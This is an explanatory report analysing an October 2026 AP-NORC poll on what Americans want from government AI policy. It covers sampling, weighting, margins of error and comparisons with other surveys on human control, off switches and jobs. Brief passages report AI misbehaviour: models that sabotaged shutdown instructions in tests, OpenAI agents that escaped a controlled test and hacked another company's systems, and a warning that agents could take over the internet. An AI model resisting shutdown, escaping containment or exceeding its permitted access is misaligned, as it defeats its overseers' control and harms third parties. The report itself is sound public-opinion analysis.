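# What Americans Want the Government to Do About AI: The AP-NORC Poll of October 2026

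## What was the poll, and how was it done?

The AP-NORC poll of October 2026 is a national survey of US adults' views on artificial intelligence (AI) and the government's role in steering it. The AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research, a joint venture of the Associated Press (AP) and NORC, a nonpartisan research institution at the University of Chicago, ran the poll, and the AP and NORC funded it. Between 24 and 28 September 2026, 2,140 adults answered the questions online or by telephone. The center published the AI results on 8 October. Labow (2026) reported in the center's summary, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, that 64 percent of adults thought AI was developing too fast and 8 percent too slowly. Ortutay and Sanders (2026) reported in the AP's news story, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, that about 8 in 10 called it extremely or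 very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and that few thought either major party had an advantage on the issue.

The interviews came at the end of a month of much public debate about AI. On 12 September Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, published an essay calling for slower development of the most powerful models. He wrote that AI agents acting outside human control might take over the entire internet in as little as six months. Within nine hours Elon Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had endorsed him (Berkowitz, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, 2026). Amodei also committed Anthropic to letting outside evaluators work inside the company with their own badges and laptops, and Altman said OpenAI would follow (ABC News, *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, 2026). Other executives disagreed. Mark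 Zuckerberg of Meta wanted each company to handle its own safety, and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia saw no need for new laws (Huamani, *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*, 2026).

President Trump responded on 13 September, during a trip to Ireland. According to Superville and Tang (2026), in *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*, he accepted that the government could set some guardrails, blamed the warnings on unnamed "negative forces", and said he wanted to keep the American lead over China. They also described a dispute much closer to most voters. Companies were building data centers, the warehouses of computers that run AI, in small towns across the country, and people in both parties objected to the loss of farmland, the strain on water supplies and rising electricity bills. The midterm elections fell on 3 November, 36 days after the last interview. People answered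 the poll while AI was both a news story and a campaign issue, so surveys from other months are needed to separate settled opinions from reactions to two weeks of headlines.

### From a list of addresses to a sample

All 2,140 people came from AmeriSpeak, NORC's standing panel of US households. The panel is probability-based, meaning that NORC recruits households by random selection and each has a known chance of being chosen. AP-NORC uses the panel for a new poll most months. AP-NORC's *Survey Methodology* (2026) for the July 2026 wave describes the procedure most fully.

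NORC picks households at random from its National Sample Frame, a list that covers about 97 percent of the US household population. In some years NORC has added addresses from postal and consumer files for states where the frame's coverage was low. The list misses people whose only address is a post office box, some homes absent from the postal service's delivery file, and some new buildings. Because it lists households, it also leaves out people in institutions such as prisons. NORC contacts the selected households by mail, email and telephone, and sends interviewers to the door. Visits cost far more than letters, but they reach some households that ignore mail.

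For each wave, NORC then draws a second random sample, this time from the members of the panel. It invites this sample by email or telephone, offers the interview in English or Spanish, and pays a small sum for completing it. In July, 1,165 people finished the survey, 1,112 on the web and 53 by telephone. NORC threw out 83 poor-quality interviews, in which the respondent skipped at least half of the questions, finished in less than a third of the median time, or gave the same answer all the way down every grid of questions ("straight-lining").

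The last step is weighting, which means counting some respondents more than others so that the sample matches the population. In July NORC weighted on age, gender, region, race and ethnicity, education, and the 2024 presidential vote. It took the targets for the vote from the official results, including turnout, and the rest from the Current Population Survey, a large government survey. For example, suppose people without a college degree make up 60 percent of adults but only 48 percent of respondents. Each of them then counts as 60/48, or 1.25 people, and each graduate as 40/52, or about 0.77. NORC weights on all the traits at once, so someone who belongs to several underrepresented groups can get a large weight.

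The vote target matters more than usual for a poll about politics. Of the 2,140 people interviewed in September, 1,066 were Democrats or leaned Democratic and only 669 were Republicans or leaned Republican, though Trump had narrowly won the popular vote less than two years before. Without weighting, the overall results would have tilted toward Democratic opinion, and the parties differ on AI. Labow reports that 76 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans think development is too fast.

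### The low response rate

Most people a pollster approaches do not take part, and a panel can lose them either at recruitment or when it invites them to a survey. In July the recruitment rate was 24.9 percent, meaning that about a quarter of the households NORC approached for the panel joined it. Of the members invited to that month's survey, 29.7 percent completed it. Multiplying the two rates gives a cumulative response rate of 7.4 percent. July's rate may not match September's, because completion varies from wave to wave. The completion rate was 28.4 percent in January (AP-NORC, 2026), 26.4 percent in May (AP-NORC's May statement, 2026) and 35.1 percent in June (AP-NORC's June statement, 2026). The cumulative rate was 6.6 percent in May and 8.7 percent in June. All four waves had the same recruitment rate.

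A rate of about 7 percent sounds disqualifying. What does the damage, though, is a difference in opinion between the people who answer and the people who don't, and the response rate only sets how much of that difference ends up in the result:

error = share who did not respond × (respondents' figure − nonrespondents' figure)

If 64 percent of respondents thought AI was moving too fast but only 59 percent of everyone else did, the true figure at July's response rate would be 59.4 percent. The poll would be 4.6 points too high, which is more than its margin of sampling error. If the share were the same in both groups, nonresponse would cause no error, however few people responded.

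Weighting removes only the part of the gap between respondents' and nonrespondents' views that comes from the traits on NORC's list, such as age, education and voting record. People who share those traits can still differ. Nearly all of July's respondents answered online, and someone who avoids screens, or who trusts no institution enough to answer its questions, may well think differently about AI from a neighbor who fills in online surveys for a small payment. It is hard to guess which way such a gap would push the results. The July questions went out in an omnibus, a monthly survey in which several clients ask about unrelated subjects, so strong feelings about any one subject probably had little to do with who took part.

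Random recruitment helps at an earlier stage, by determining who is invited. An opt-in sample has no such stage because it consists of people who volunteered for online surveys, and the response rate alone doesn't show which kind of sample a poll used. *Americans on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), from the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation, surveyed 1,202 adults from commercial opt-in panels and had a response rate of 7.9 percent, slightly above AmeriSpeak's in July. It also weighted the answers, using a longer list of traits than NORC did. But nobody knows what chance a given American had of being in those panels, and the usual formula for sampling error requires that chance to be known.

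Nonresponse could matter more for some findings than for others. In the poll, 8 in 10 want the government to keep AI under human control. With a 7.4 percent response rate, the true share could be below half only if support among nonrespondents were under 48 percent, a gap of more than 32 points that weighting had not reduced. That is very hard to believe. For the 64 percent who think AI is developing too fast, a gap of about 15 points would be enough, which is unlikely but more plausible. Where two answers are only a few points apart, an ordinary amount of bias remaining after weighting could reverse their order.

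Repeating the poll cannot rule out a bias in the panel either. The topline, which gives the exact question wording and full results, shows that 26 percent of adults said the country was heading in the right direction in both July and September (AP-NORC, 2026). Two separate samples from the panel gave the same answer, which is reassuring about sampling error, but a bias built into the panel would have affected both.

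### The margin of error

The luck of the draw is the one kind of error that pollsters can put a number on. The margin of sampling error is the range around a result within which the population figure should fall in 95 of 100 such samples. For a simple random sample, in which every adult has the same chance of selection and the same weight, the formula is

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

where n is the number of interviews and p the share giving an answer. Pollsters set p at one half, which yields the widest margin. With n at 2,140 the result is 2.1 percentage points. AP-NORC gives 2.9.

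The gap between the two numbers comes mostly from weighting. When some people count for much more than others, the result depends on fewer of them and varies more from sample to sample. Statisticians express this loss of precision as a design effect, the square of the ratio between the actual margin and the simple one, which here is (2.9 / 2.1)², or about 1.9. Dividing 2,140 by the design effect, using unrounded figures, gives about 1,140, so the September poll is about as precise as a simple random sample of 1,140 interviews. In the invented example with college graduates, the uneven weights would produce a design effect of only 1.06, so NORC's real weights must be much more uneven, although the way it builds the panel may also add to the design effect.

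A design effect of 1.9 is a little high but not unusual. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 1,330 adults from another probability-based panel, had a design effect of 1.68. AP-NORC's own July poll works out at about 1.7. AP-NORC's April topline (2026) lists 2,596 adults and a margin of error of 2.6 points, which implies about 1.8. The design effect was higher in June because AP-NORC deliberately included more Jewish adults than their share of the population, so that it could study them separately, and then had to weight them back down. The June poll's margin of error was 2.8 points with 3,040 interviews, only slightly smaller than September's with 900 fewer.

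The margins of error are wider for the party groups. AP-NORC counts independents who say they lean toward a party ("leaners") among that party's supporters. The remaining independents are a small group that also includes people who named another party or gave no answer. The last two columns here are calculated from the first two in the same way.

| Group | Interviews | Reported margin (points) | Margin if simple random (points) | Equivalent simple random interviews |
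|---|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 2,140 | 2.9 | 2.1 | about 1,140 |
| Democrats, with leaners | 1,066 | 4.3 | 3.0 | about 520 |
| Republicans, with leaners | 669 | 4.7 | 3.8 | about 430 |
| Independents, other, no answer | 405 | 6.6 | 4.9 | about 220 |

The margin of error for a comparison between two groups is larger than either group's own margin. For Democrats against Republicans, it is √(4.3² + 4.7²), or about 6.4 points. The 22-point gap between the parties on the speed of AI is well outside that margin, but a gap of four or five points would not be a clear difference. Among independents, a result of 50 percent could reflect a true figure between about 43 and 57 percent.

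The margin of sampling error is somewhat smaller for results far from 50 percent. At 80 percent, the formula gives 2.3 points for the full sample instead of the headline 2.9, so the "8 in 10" findings are accurate to within two or three points, counting only sampling error. AP-NORC cautioned in its July statement that sampling error is only one of many possible sources of error.

### What the poll asked

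The questions on AI were part of a longer questionnaire that also covered the direction of the country and Trump's handling of the presidency, the economy and immigration. On several of those questions, AP-NORC gave half the sample the answer options in reverse order, and it shuffled the list of issues on which people judged Trump. Pollsters routinely do both to guard against people's tendency to favor whatever comes first.

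On AI, the center asked whether the technology was developing too fast, too slowly or at about the right pace, whether people approved of Trump's handling of it, and which party they trusted to do a better job. Asked about the coming election, 21 percent said they had used AI, or planned to use it, to learn about a candidate or an issue on the ballot. In the remaining questions, respondents said how important each of six aims should be in the government's approach to AI: keeping AI under human control, protecting US workers, minimizing environmental harm, growing the economy, promoting technological innovation, and competing with other countries such as China.

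## What do Americans want the government to put first?

More people gave high ratings to keeping AI under human control and to protecting US workers than to any of the other four aims. Competing with China, President Trump's reason for resisting a slowdown, came last. In their AP story, Ortutay and Sanders gave the results in rounded form:

| Aim for the government's approach to AI | Adults calling it extremely or very important |
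|---|---|
| Keeping AI under human control | about 8 in 10 |
| Protecting US workers | about 8 in 10 |
| Minimizing environmental harm | most |
| Growing the US economy | most |
| Promoting technological innovation | about half |
| Competing with other countries such as China | slightly fewer than for innovation |

Because the figures are rounded, the top two priorities, control and workers, may be level or a few points apart, and sampling error alone could account for a gap of a point or two. For the environment and the economy, "most" could mean 55 percent or 75 percent. The totals also don't show that the parties disagree over the environment, the economy and China.

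"Highly important" here combines two answers, "extremely" and "very", which can hide differences in how strongly people feel. For example, in Pew Research Center's *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (2025), a survey of 5,023 adults from another randomly recruited panel, 75 percent of adults under 30 and 72 percent of those 65 and older said it is extremely or very important for people to understand what AI is. But 40 percent of the younger adults said "extremely", compared with 31 percent of the older ones.

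A rating below the top two does not mean opposition either. On that same question, 73 percent of all adults chose "extremely" or "very", another fifth said "somewhat", and 6 percent said "not too" or "not at all". The half of adults who did not rate innovation highly in the AP-NORC poll probably include many who think it matters somewhat.

### How a rating question works

People rated each aim separately, so someone who called human control extremely important could also call the other five aims extremely important. The results therefore rank the aims by how many people consider each one important, which may differ from the order people would choose if they had to give something up.

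The aim that more people rate as important can differ from the one most would choose if they had to pick. Suppose that 80 people out of 100 rate protecting workers "very important" and 60 rate economic growth "extremely important". Protecting workers leads by 20 points. But if a policy would help one aim at the expense of the other, the 60 would presumably pick growth because they rated it higher, and growth would win by 60 to 40.

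A forced-choice question, which makes people pick one option over another, can show what they put first. Sometimes the order holds up when people have to choose. In a Fox News poll from May, most registered voters put protecting the public interest ahead of promoting innovation (Balara, 2026, *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*). Other times, the choice separates priorities that look tied. When asked whether economic disruption or AI falling out of human control worries them more, voters lean toward economic disruption, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Americans want to feel in control of AI*.

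Ratings are also prone to straight-lining, where people give every item the same answer, because pollsters usually set the items out in a grid. In a February poll on foreign affairs by AP-NORC (2026), four items in one grid, from the use of nuclear weapons to relationships with allies, got almost identical results, with 26 to 28 percent choosing one of the top two answers. This may have been straight-lining, or people may have held the same view of all four. But ratings of the six AI aims ranged over roughly 30 percentage points, so many people must have told them apart. The high figures for control and workers therefore reflect more than a habit of calling everything important.

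### The same people want several things

The ratings are often easiest to picture as rival camps, one that wants safeguards and another that wants progress. Simple arithmetic rules most of that out. For any two aims,

share rating both highly ≥ share rating the first highly + share rating the second highly − 100

Eighty percent of adults rated control highly, and 80 percent rated workers highly. Between 60 and 80 percent must therefore have rated both highly. The minimum is 60 percent because only 20 percent of adults did not rate control highly, so they can make up at most 20 of the 80 percent who rated workers highly.

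Since 80 percent of adults rate human control highly and 50 percent rate innovation highly, at least 30 percent (80 + 50 − 100) and at most 50 percent rate both highly. At least three in five of the people who rate innovation highly therefore also rate control highly. At most 20 percent of adults rate innovation highly but not control, while between 30 and 50 percent rate control highly but not innovation.

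These results are approximate because the percentages used to calculate them are rounded. If "about 8 in 10" means 77 percent and "about half" means 47, the minimum overlap falls to 54 percent for control and workers and to 24 percent for control and innovation. With the original figures, as few as 10 percent of adults could rate control, workers and innovation all highly, although the true share could be several times that.

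The minimum also assumes that people's ratings are as negatively correlated as the totals allow, which is unlikely. Pew Research Center measured the actual overlap on a related pair of questions in June 2025, when it asked people to rate AI's risks and benefits for society separately. It found that 57 percent rated the risks high, 25 percent rated the benefits high, and 15 percent did both. People who rated the benefits high were therefore about as likely as adults in general to rate the risks high (about 60 percent compared with 57 percent).

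The half of adults who rate innovation highly are therefore not necessarily opponents of controls on AI. The figures don't show how people who want both would react to a rule that made AI safer but slowed it down.

### Is AI moving too fast?

Asked to pick a single answer about the pace of AI development, 64 percent of adults in the AP-NORC poll said it was too fast, 27 percent said it was about right and 8 percent said it was too slow. The interviews took place less than two weeks after the heads of several AI companies had called for slower development, so an earlier poll is useful for comparison.

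In *Americans and AI 2026*, Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) provide a comparison from the Pew Research Center's panel. In mid-February they asked 5,119 adults whether AI was advancing too quickly, too slowly or at about the right pace, and also accepted "not sure" as an answer. A Fox News poll from January provides a third comparison. Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence* explains that the poll asked only registered voters this question, and that it was about the use of AI in the United States. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives the exact figures.

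| Survey | Too fast (%) | About right (%) | Too slow (%) | Not sure (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP-NORC, September 2026 | 64 | 27 | 8 | no figure given |
| Gottfried and colleagues, February 2026 | 63 | 19 | 2 | 16 |
| Fox News, January 2026 | 59 | 33 | 6 | no figure given |

A majority of Americans already thought AI was moving too fast in February, well before the executives spoke up, and the share was almost the same in September. The September headlines therefore can't have created that majority.

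It is harder to tell whether they enlarged it, because the February survey had a "not sure" option, which one person in six chose. That survey had 8 points fewer than the AP-NORC poll for "about right" and 6 fewer for "too slow", but only 1 fewer for "too fast". The simplest explanation is that people without a real view tend to choose the middle answer when they can't easily say they are unsure, and some choose "too slow". The Fox News figures fit this explanation. They leave only about 2 percent for any other reply, and the middle answer got 33 percent.

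But the surveys also differ in wording and date, and the Fox News poll left out adults who are not registered to vote. Proving the effect of offering "not sure" would take an experiment in which a pollster offers it to a random half of one sample. Without one, it remains possible that opinion softened between February and September. That would be the case if the undecided in February, when pressed, would have split like everyone else, who answered 75 percent too quickly, 23 percent about right and 2 percent too slowly. The safest conclusion is that somewhat more than 6 in 10 adults hold the "too quickly" view firmly enough to give it in either format. The 27 percent who said "about right" hold their view less firmly, and probably include some people who had never thought about the issue.

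People who say AI is moving "too fast" are judging the technology, which isn't the same as asking the government to slow it down. People can also worry about AI without minding its speed. Kelly Opp, a 62-year-old Republican in Albuquerque, told Ortutay and Sanders that AI could make people lazy and take away their personal connections, but also said "the speed doesn't really bother me".

### What people bring up unprompted

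The pollster chose the subject of all these questions. In an open-ended question, people answer in their own words, and the pollster sorts the answers into categories afterwards. Far fewer people will mention any given worry this way, but those who do already had it in mind.

Pew Research Center asked the 57 percent of adults who rated AI's risks high for their main reason. The most common reason, given by 27 percent, was that AI erodes human abilities and connections, for example by making people lazy or less able to think critically. Eighteen percent mentioned false or unreliable information, 17 percent mentioned people's ability to control AI, and 11 percent mentioned crime and other malicious uses. Nine percent mentioned job loss, according to New Space Economy (2025), a website that summarized the results. An answer could count toward more than one category.

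Only the 57 percent of adults who rated the risks higher were asked this question, so the 17 percent of them who raised control make up about 10 percent of all adults. For jobs, the figure is about 5 percent. Some of the people who rated the risks lower might have mentioned either one if asked. The control category is also broad. The center illustrates it with an answer from a man in his sixties who thought society would be too slow to regulate AI, which is different from fearing that machines will turn on their makers. That fear was present too. Eileen Yam, who directs the center's research on science and society, told the 80,000 Hours podcast that a notable share of the open-ended answers invoked *Terminator* and *2001: A Space Odyssey*.

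Jobs ranked much higher among people's concerns in 2026. Change Research's *Americans Feel AI's Impact and Worry About the Future* (2026) asked 1,741 voters in February how they expected AI to change things over the next five years. Job loss and economic displacement was the most common theme by a wide margin, raised by roughly one in five of those who answered, followed by misinformation and then the decline of human skills. Loss of control was not among the leading themes. The following month, Slingshot Strategies' *Americans on AI, In Their Own Words* (2026) began collecting spoken answers from 1,087 adults. Their most common worries were a lack of regulation, job loss and misinformation, and a few people said that even the builders of AI don't seem to control it.

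Part of the rise in job worries may be real, since AI-related layoffs had been in the news by then. The wording must also have mattered, because asking how AI will change things in five years is more likely to make people think of work than asking about risks to society. Both of the AP-NORC poll's top aims correspond to worries that people raise without prompting, though jobs seem to come to mind more readily than control. Some people raise both, such as Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver in rural Minnesota, who told Ortutay and Sanders that his first concern was losing his job to self-driving trucks and then brought up *Terminator*.

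The gap between the two kinds of question is bigger for the environment. Most adults in the AP-NORC poll rated minimizing environmental harm highly. In the open-ended answers that Change Research collected, only dozens of people mentioned water, energy or data centers, and a disproportionate share of them were younger women. Many people evidently care about the subject when a pollster names it, but it isn't the first thing that comes to mind when they think of AI.

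A list has the same effect on worries about control. In June 2026 the public affairs firm Narrative Strategies showed 1,033 registered voters a list of concerns and let them choose as many as they liked. Of these voters, 48 percent chose job losses and 46 percent chose humans losing control of powerful AI systems, several times the share who had mentioned control unprompted a year earlier. The open-ended figure understates how many people worry about control, because most give only one or two reasons. The list figure includes the others who worry about it, along with some who hadn't thought about it until they read the list.

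On that list, voters most often ticked misinformation, scams or fake content (59 percent) and privacy (50 percent). Unsafe use of AI by children and teenagers tied with loss of control at 46 percent. Misinformation, privacy and unsafe use by young people were not among the six aims in the AP-NORC poll, so it is impossible to know how they would have ranked there. Stephanie Stewart, a junior-high science teacher in Utah who uses AI to prepare assignments, told Ortutay and Sanders that children, teenagers and people's privacy all needed protection.

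## What does "human control" mean to people, and do they fear losing it?

In the AP-NORC poll, about 8 in 10 adults called it highly important for the government to keep AI under human control. People can hold that view without fearing that AI will escape control, just as they can consider fire safety very important without expecting their house to burn down. In the center's summary, Labow gives no figure for how many expect humans to lose control. Ortutay and Sanders write that the risk of powerful models evading control has been emerging as "a more pressing concern", but they are describing the public debate and attach no percentage to it.

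The phrase "human control" is also vague. It can mean that people make the final decisions, such as when a parole board rather than a program decides who leaves prison. It can also mean that people can stop a powerful system when it does something they don't want. A system can be under human control in one sense but not the other. If software rejects insurance claims before anyone has looked at them, people aren't making the decisions, even though the insurer could easily switch the software off. An advanced system might refer every important decision to its operators and still be very hard to shut down if it ever stopped doing so.

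### People making the final decisions

Hardly anyone wants AI to make important decisions about people by itself. According to Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*, fewer than 1 in 10 adults would let AI decide without human oversight who gets a job, a loan, a college place or parole, or who goes first for a medical procedure. The July 2026 survey used an opt-in sample of 5,154 adults, with quotas for traits such as age, gender and region, but the sample would have to be extremely unrepresentative for a majority view to get less than 10 percent support.

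People disagree much more about what AI may do short of making the decision itself. Between 45 and 54 percent, depending on the decision, wanted no AI involved. For hiring, 34 percent would let AI assist as long as it didn't make the final decision, and 26 percent would allow this for parole. People in both groups could sincerely tell AP-NORC that human control is extremely important, yet they would want different rules. A law requiring a manager to approve every hiring decision an AI proposed would satisfy those who accept assistance but do little for the larger group who want no AI involved.

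About three-quarters of adults in the survey also said that employers, companies and schools should tell people when AI is evaluating them or making decisions about them, and fewer than 6 percent disagreed. This kind of human control depends on disclosure, because people need to know that a machine made a decision before they can ask for a human to reconsider it.

In healthcare, how much human control people want depends on the task. In June, Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini (2026), in *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare*, asked 3,488 adults from the Pew Research Center's randomly recruited panel about eight tasks. When the task was translating for a patient, 26 percent were open to AI working alone, another 52 percent were open to it if a human did a final review, and 12 percent wanted no AI. When it was deciding on insurance claims, only 5 percent were open to AI working alone, and 46 percent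 wanted no AI. Reading scans and lab tests fell in between, with about half or more open to AI if a human reviewed its work.

People therefore want more human involvement as the stakes rise, but they want some even when the stakes are fairly low. For example, two-thirds of those who were open to AI translation wanted a human to check it. People seem to worry about mistakes and to want a person to turn to when one happens. They can want a human to review a rejected insurance claim without imagining that machines will rebel.

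Worry about mistakes doesn't explain all of it either. Yam and colleagues found that 60 percent of adults were uncomfortable with AI being used in their own care, such as for diagnosis and treatment, but only 36 percent thought AI would make patients' health worse. So at least 24 percent (60 − 36) were uncomfortable without expecting worse health. About half of adults thought AI would harm the relationship between patients and doctors, which may be what concerns some of this group. They could also want a human doctor for the same reason people want a human judge, because they think a person should answer for the decision.

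The preference also doesn't seem to come from unfamiliarity with AI. In the Rutgers University survey, 72 percent of adults had used at least one major AI tool, and 27 percent used AI every day. Among daily users, 48 percent said they were worried about AI, compared with half of all adults.

People also seem to apply their personal preferences about AI to public policy. In March, CBS News' *Poll analysis on what things AI, rather than people, should do* (2026) drew on interviews with 2,500 adults. Those who wouldn't want AI to handle their finances or drive their taxi were more likely to say the military shouldn't use it to analyze intelligence. Someone answering AP-NORC's question about the government may also have been thinking of a bank, a boss or a doctor.

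### Being able to stop a powerful system

The AI Policy Institute, a group that campaigns for AI safety rules, asked about the other meaning in June. It surveyed 1,007 likely voters over two days, using online opt-in panels, and weighted the answers by gender, race, education, age and 2024 vote. It reports a margin of error of 4.2 points, though the true uncertainty of an opt-in sample is unknown. The institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) gives the exact wording of three statements that respondents could agree or disagree with. One was, "There should be a guaranteed 'off switch' for the most powerful AI systems."

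| Statement (shortened, except for the quoted words) | Agree (%) | Disagree (%) | Not sure (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The most powerful AI systems should have a guaranteed "off switch" | 86 | 6 | 9 |
| There is "a serious risk of losing control" as AI grows more powerful, and Congress should ensure that it is addressed | 84 | 7 | 10 |
| Companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they "can demonstrate they can control them" | 82 | 8 | 10 |

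*The AI Safety Majority* (2026), the AI Policy Institute's report on the poll, concludes that voters want the most powerful systems "built only if they can be shut down and kept under human control". This summarizes several answers, as pollsters didn't ask whether companies should build systems only if they can be shut down. The off switch was in a separate statement from the one about building, which called for proof of control but didn't mention a switch.

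The figures also probably overstate how firmly people hold these views. Some respondents agree with almost any reasonable-sounding statement, and these three came with no argument against them. In the same poll, voters were given the case for and against each of three proposals for testing or reviewing AI models, and support ranged from 59 to 71 percent. The opposing arguments may explain some of the difference, but they can't explain all of it because the proposals were also different from the statements.

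The second statement is also flawed because it combines a claim that the risk is serious with a demand on Congress. A voter who thinks the risk is small but would like Congress to look into it can only agree with both parts or reject both. The 84 percent therefore does not measure how many people fear losing control.

The age pattern in the AI Policy Institute's poll is another reason for caution about its sample. Only 41 percent of voters under 35 were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 73 percent of those 65 and older. Surveys of two randomly recruited panels found the opposite pattern. Ortutay and Sanders report more concern among people under 30 than among those 60 or older, and Yam and colleagues found that 45 percent of adults under 30, but only 26 percent of those 65 and older, expected AI to make patients' health worse. The questions differed, and young people who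 are likely to vote may not resemble those who aren't. But a reversal this large makes the institute's results for young voters hard to rely on, including its finding that 74 percent of them want an off switch.

Even if the wording and the sample together added 20 points to the support for an off switch, two-thirds of all voters would still want one.

Most voters agreed with the item, but it didn't name a mechanism. The institute describes several that researchers discuss. A government could control access to the specialized chips that run the most powerful systems. A company could cut off its customers' access to a model or restrict what the model can do. As a last resort, someone could disconnect a data center's power or network. None of these is guaranteed to work. Some models have sabotaged shutdown instructions in controlled tests, and researchers still consider reliable shutdown an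 unsolved problem.

An earlier survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), which also campaigns on AI safety, asked whether such systems should be built at all. A majority of Americans thought AI at the level of human experts should never be developed, or should be developed only after its makers had confirmed that it was safe and could be controlled. Half thought advanced AI was very likely to cause significant harm to humanity if developed without proper safeguards. People who agree with this may still think the danger is manageable with safeguards, and may want controls because they expect them to work.

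### How many people are worried?

By September, people could base their worries on real events. OpenAI had disclosed that over the summer its AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, escaped a controlled test and hacked into another company's systems, and that neither company knew at first. Reuters' *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (2026) mentions this as background to a poll of 1,277 adults by the research company Ipsos, which ended four days before AP-NORC's interviews began. In the Ipsos poll, 69 percent said they had followed the news about AI companies calling for slower development and more oversight. That figure doesn't show how many had heard about the escape, but the two stories were part of the same debate.

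The most direct measure of fear from that month is Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national poll of adults released on 30 September. The university's polling institute ran it with the schools of computing and business. When asked how concerned they were that future AI systems could threaten human survival, 38 percent said very concerned, 35 percent somewhat, 14 percent not so concerned and 11 percent not concerned at all.

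That makes 73 percent with at least some concern, but the question asks what future systems "could potentially" do, so it is easy to express some concern. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 1 in 100 might reasonably be somewhat concerned, given what is at stake. The 38 percent who are very concerned are a better guide to how many people find the prospect frightening.

The question also doesn't specify how AI would threaten survival. A terrorist who used AI to design a virus would threaten humanity even if the AI did exactly what he told it to. The pollsters therefore asked which concerned people more, humans using AI to harm humanity or autonomous AI agents doing so. Fifty-two percent chose humans using AI, and 33 percent chose autonomous agents. Another 2 percent volunteered that there would be no harm to humanity, and 12 percent gave no opinion.

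Because this was a forced-choice question, the 52 percent may include many who also fear autonomous agents. Earlier in September, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that most Americans worried about AI models acting on their own to harm people. A majority can have this worry while only a third put it ahead of misuse. Even so, the 73 percent depends heavily on fears of people misusing AI. At least 40 percent of adults (73 − 33), more than half of those concerned about human survival, did not name autonomous agents as the greater danger.

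Off switches and human supervision also work differently against the two dangers. Operators need a way to stop an AI that acts against their wishes. But if the operators are the ones doing harm, the AI is already under human control, and the public needs control over the operators. "Keeping AI under human control" fits the first danger better, though a respondent worried about criminals or careless companies might still have called it extremely important.

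### Is fear growing?

YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports a poll taken for *The Economist* between 18 and 21 September, in which 53 percent of Democrats, 45 percent of independents and 29 percent of Republicans said the risks of AI were "very serious". If the three groups were the same size, that would be about 42 percent of adults, close to the 38 percent in the Quinnipiac poll who were very concerned about survival. The two figures measure different things, since a serious risk could be to jobs, privacy or elections, but by either measure a large minority of adults is strongly alarmed.

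YouGov says concerns are rising quickly, and other polls offer some support for this. Reuters reports that 39 percent of adults thought AI was having a negative impact on society in September, up from 36 percent in August and the highest share since Ipsos first asked in March. Each poll had a margin of error of about 3 points, which makes the margin for the change about 4 points, so sampling error alone could explain the 3-point rise. The new high after several months of polling is stronger evidence of growing concern than the change from August.

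Other opinions changed little. The Quinnipiac University Poll found in September that 53 percent expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, about the same as in March. The share of adults who thought AI was moving too fast was also nearly the same in September as in February. People may have become more alarmed about what AI might do to the world without changing their minds about how it was affecting them. If so, these general measures would understate the effect of the summer's news on the fear of losing control.

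### How much of the support for control is fear?

Strong alarm about AI can't account for most Republican support for human control. Democrats were almost twice as likely as Republicans to call AI's risks very serious, but Labow reports that similar shares of both parties rated human control highly. If fear were the main reason for wanting control, Republican support should be much lower than Democratic support. Only 29 percent of Republicans called the risks very serious, so if 80 percent of each party rated control highly, at least 51 percent of Republicans did so without thinking the risks very serious. The same is true of at least 27 percent of Democrats. These figures combine two polls, and many of these people may still think the risks somewhat serious.

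The same arithmetic works for all adults. Applying the overlap formula for ratings to the AP-NORC result of about 80 percent and the Quinnipiac results gives limits on how many supporters of human control share each worry. These limits are approximate because one figure is rounded and the two polls interviewed separate samples, though at about the same time.

| Worry in the Quinnipiac poll | All adults (%) | Possible range among those who rate human control highly (%) |
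|---|---|---|
| Very or somewhat concerned that AI could threaten human survival | 73 | 66 to 91 |
| Very concerned that it could | 38 | 23 to 48 |
| More concerned about autonomous agents than about people using AI to do harm | 33 | 16 to 41 |

At least two-thirds of the supporters therefore have some concern about human survival, but fewer than half can be very concerned. At most about two-fifths can consider autonomous AI the greater worry, and a third would if supporters answered just like other adults. The true figure may be somewhat higher than a third, since people who fear runaway AI have an obvious reason to want control over it.

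Some people who are not afraid for humanity still want rules. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86 percent supported independent safety standards for AI companies, 13 points more than were concerned about humanity's survival. People may also think of control as something they personally lack. Ron Theusch, the truck driver who brought up *Terminator*, told Ortutay and Sanders, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it". Young Americans in focus groups for *The New York Times* worried that AI was moving power from workers to companies and employers, according to the researcher who ran the groups, in an article for the Foundation for American Innovation. A reliable off switch would not address that concern if employers controlled it.

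The wish for people to make the final decisions could explain the AP-NORC poll's 8 in 10 on its own, because more than 9 in 10 adults would not let AI decide alone on matters such as hiring and parole. Fear of runaway AI adds to that wish, and the 2026 incidents gave people good reason to be afraid. But the poll result is not evidence that 80 percent of Americans expect AI to escape human control. A fairer estimate is that about a third of that 80 percent worry more about autonomous AI than about its misuse, and that most of the others want a person to remain responsible for what AI does, whether or not they think it could escape control.

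## What do people want when they ask the government to protect workers?

About 8 in 10 adults told AP-NORC that protecting US workers should be a highly important aim of the government's approach to AI. The question did not specify how the government should protect them. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver whom Ortutay and Sanders interviewed, pictures "a train of self-driving trucks 24/7" on Interstate 35. The government could protect him by keeping driverless trucks off the highway so that he could keep driving. It could also protect him after the trucks replaced him, by paying for him to learn another trade, topping up his wages if the next job paid less, or taxing the trucking companies and sending him a check.

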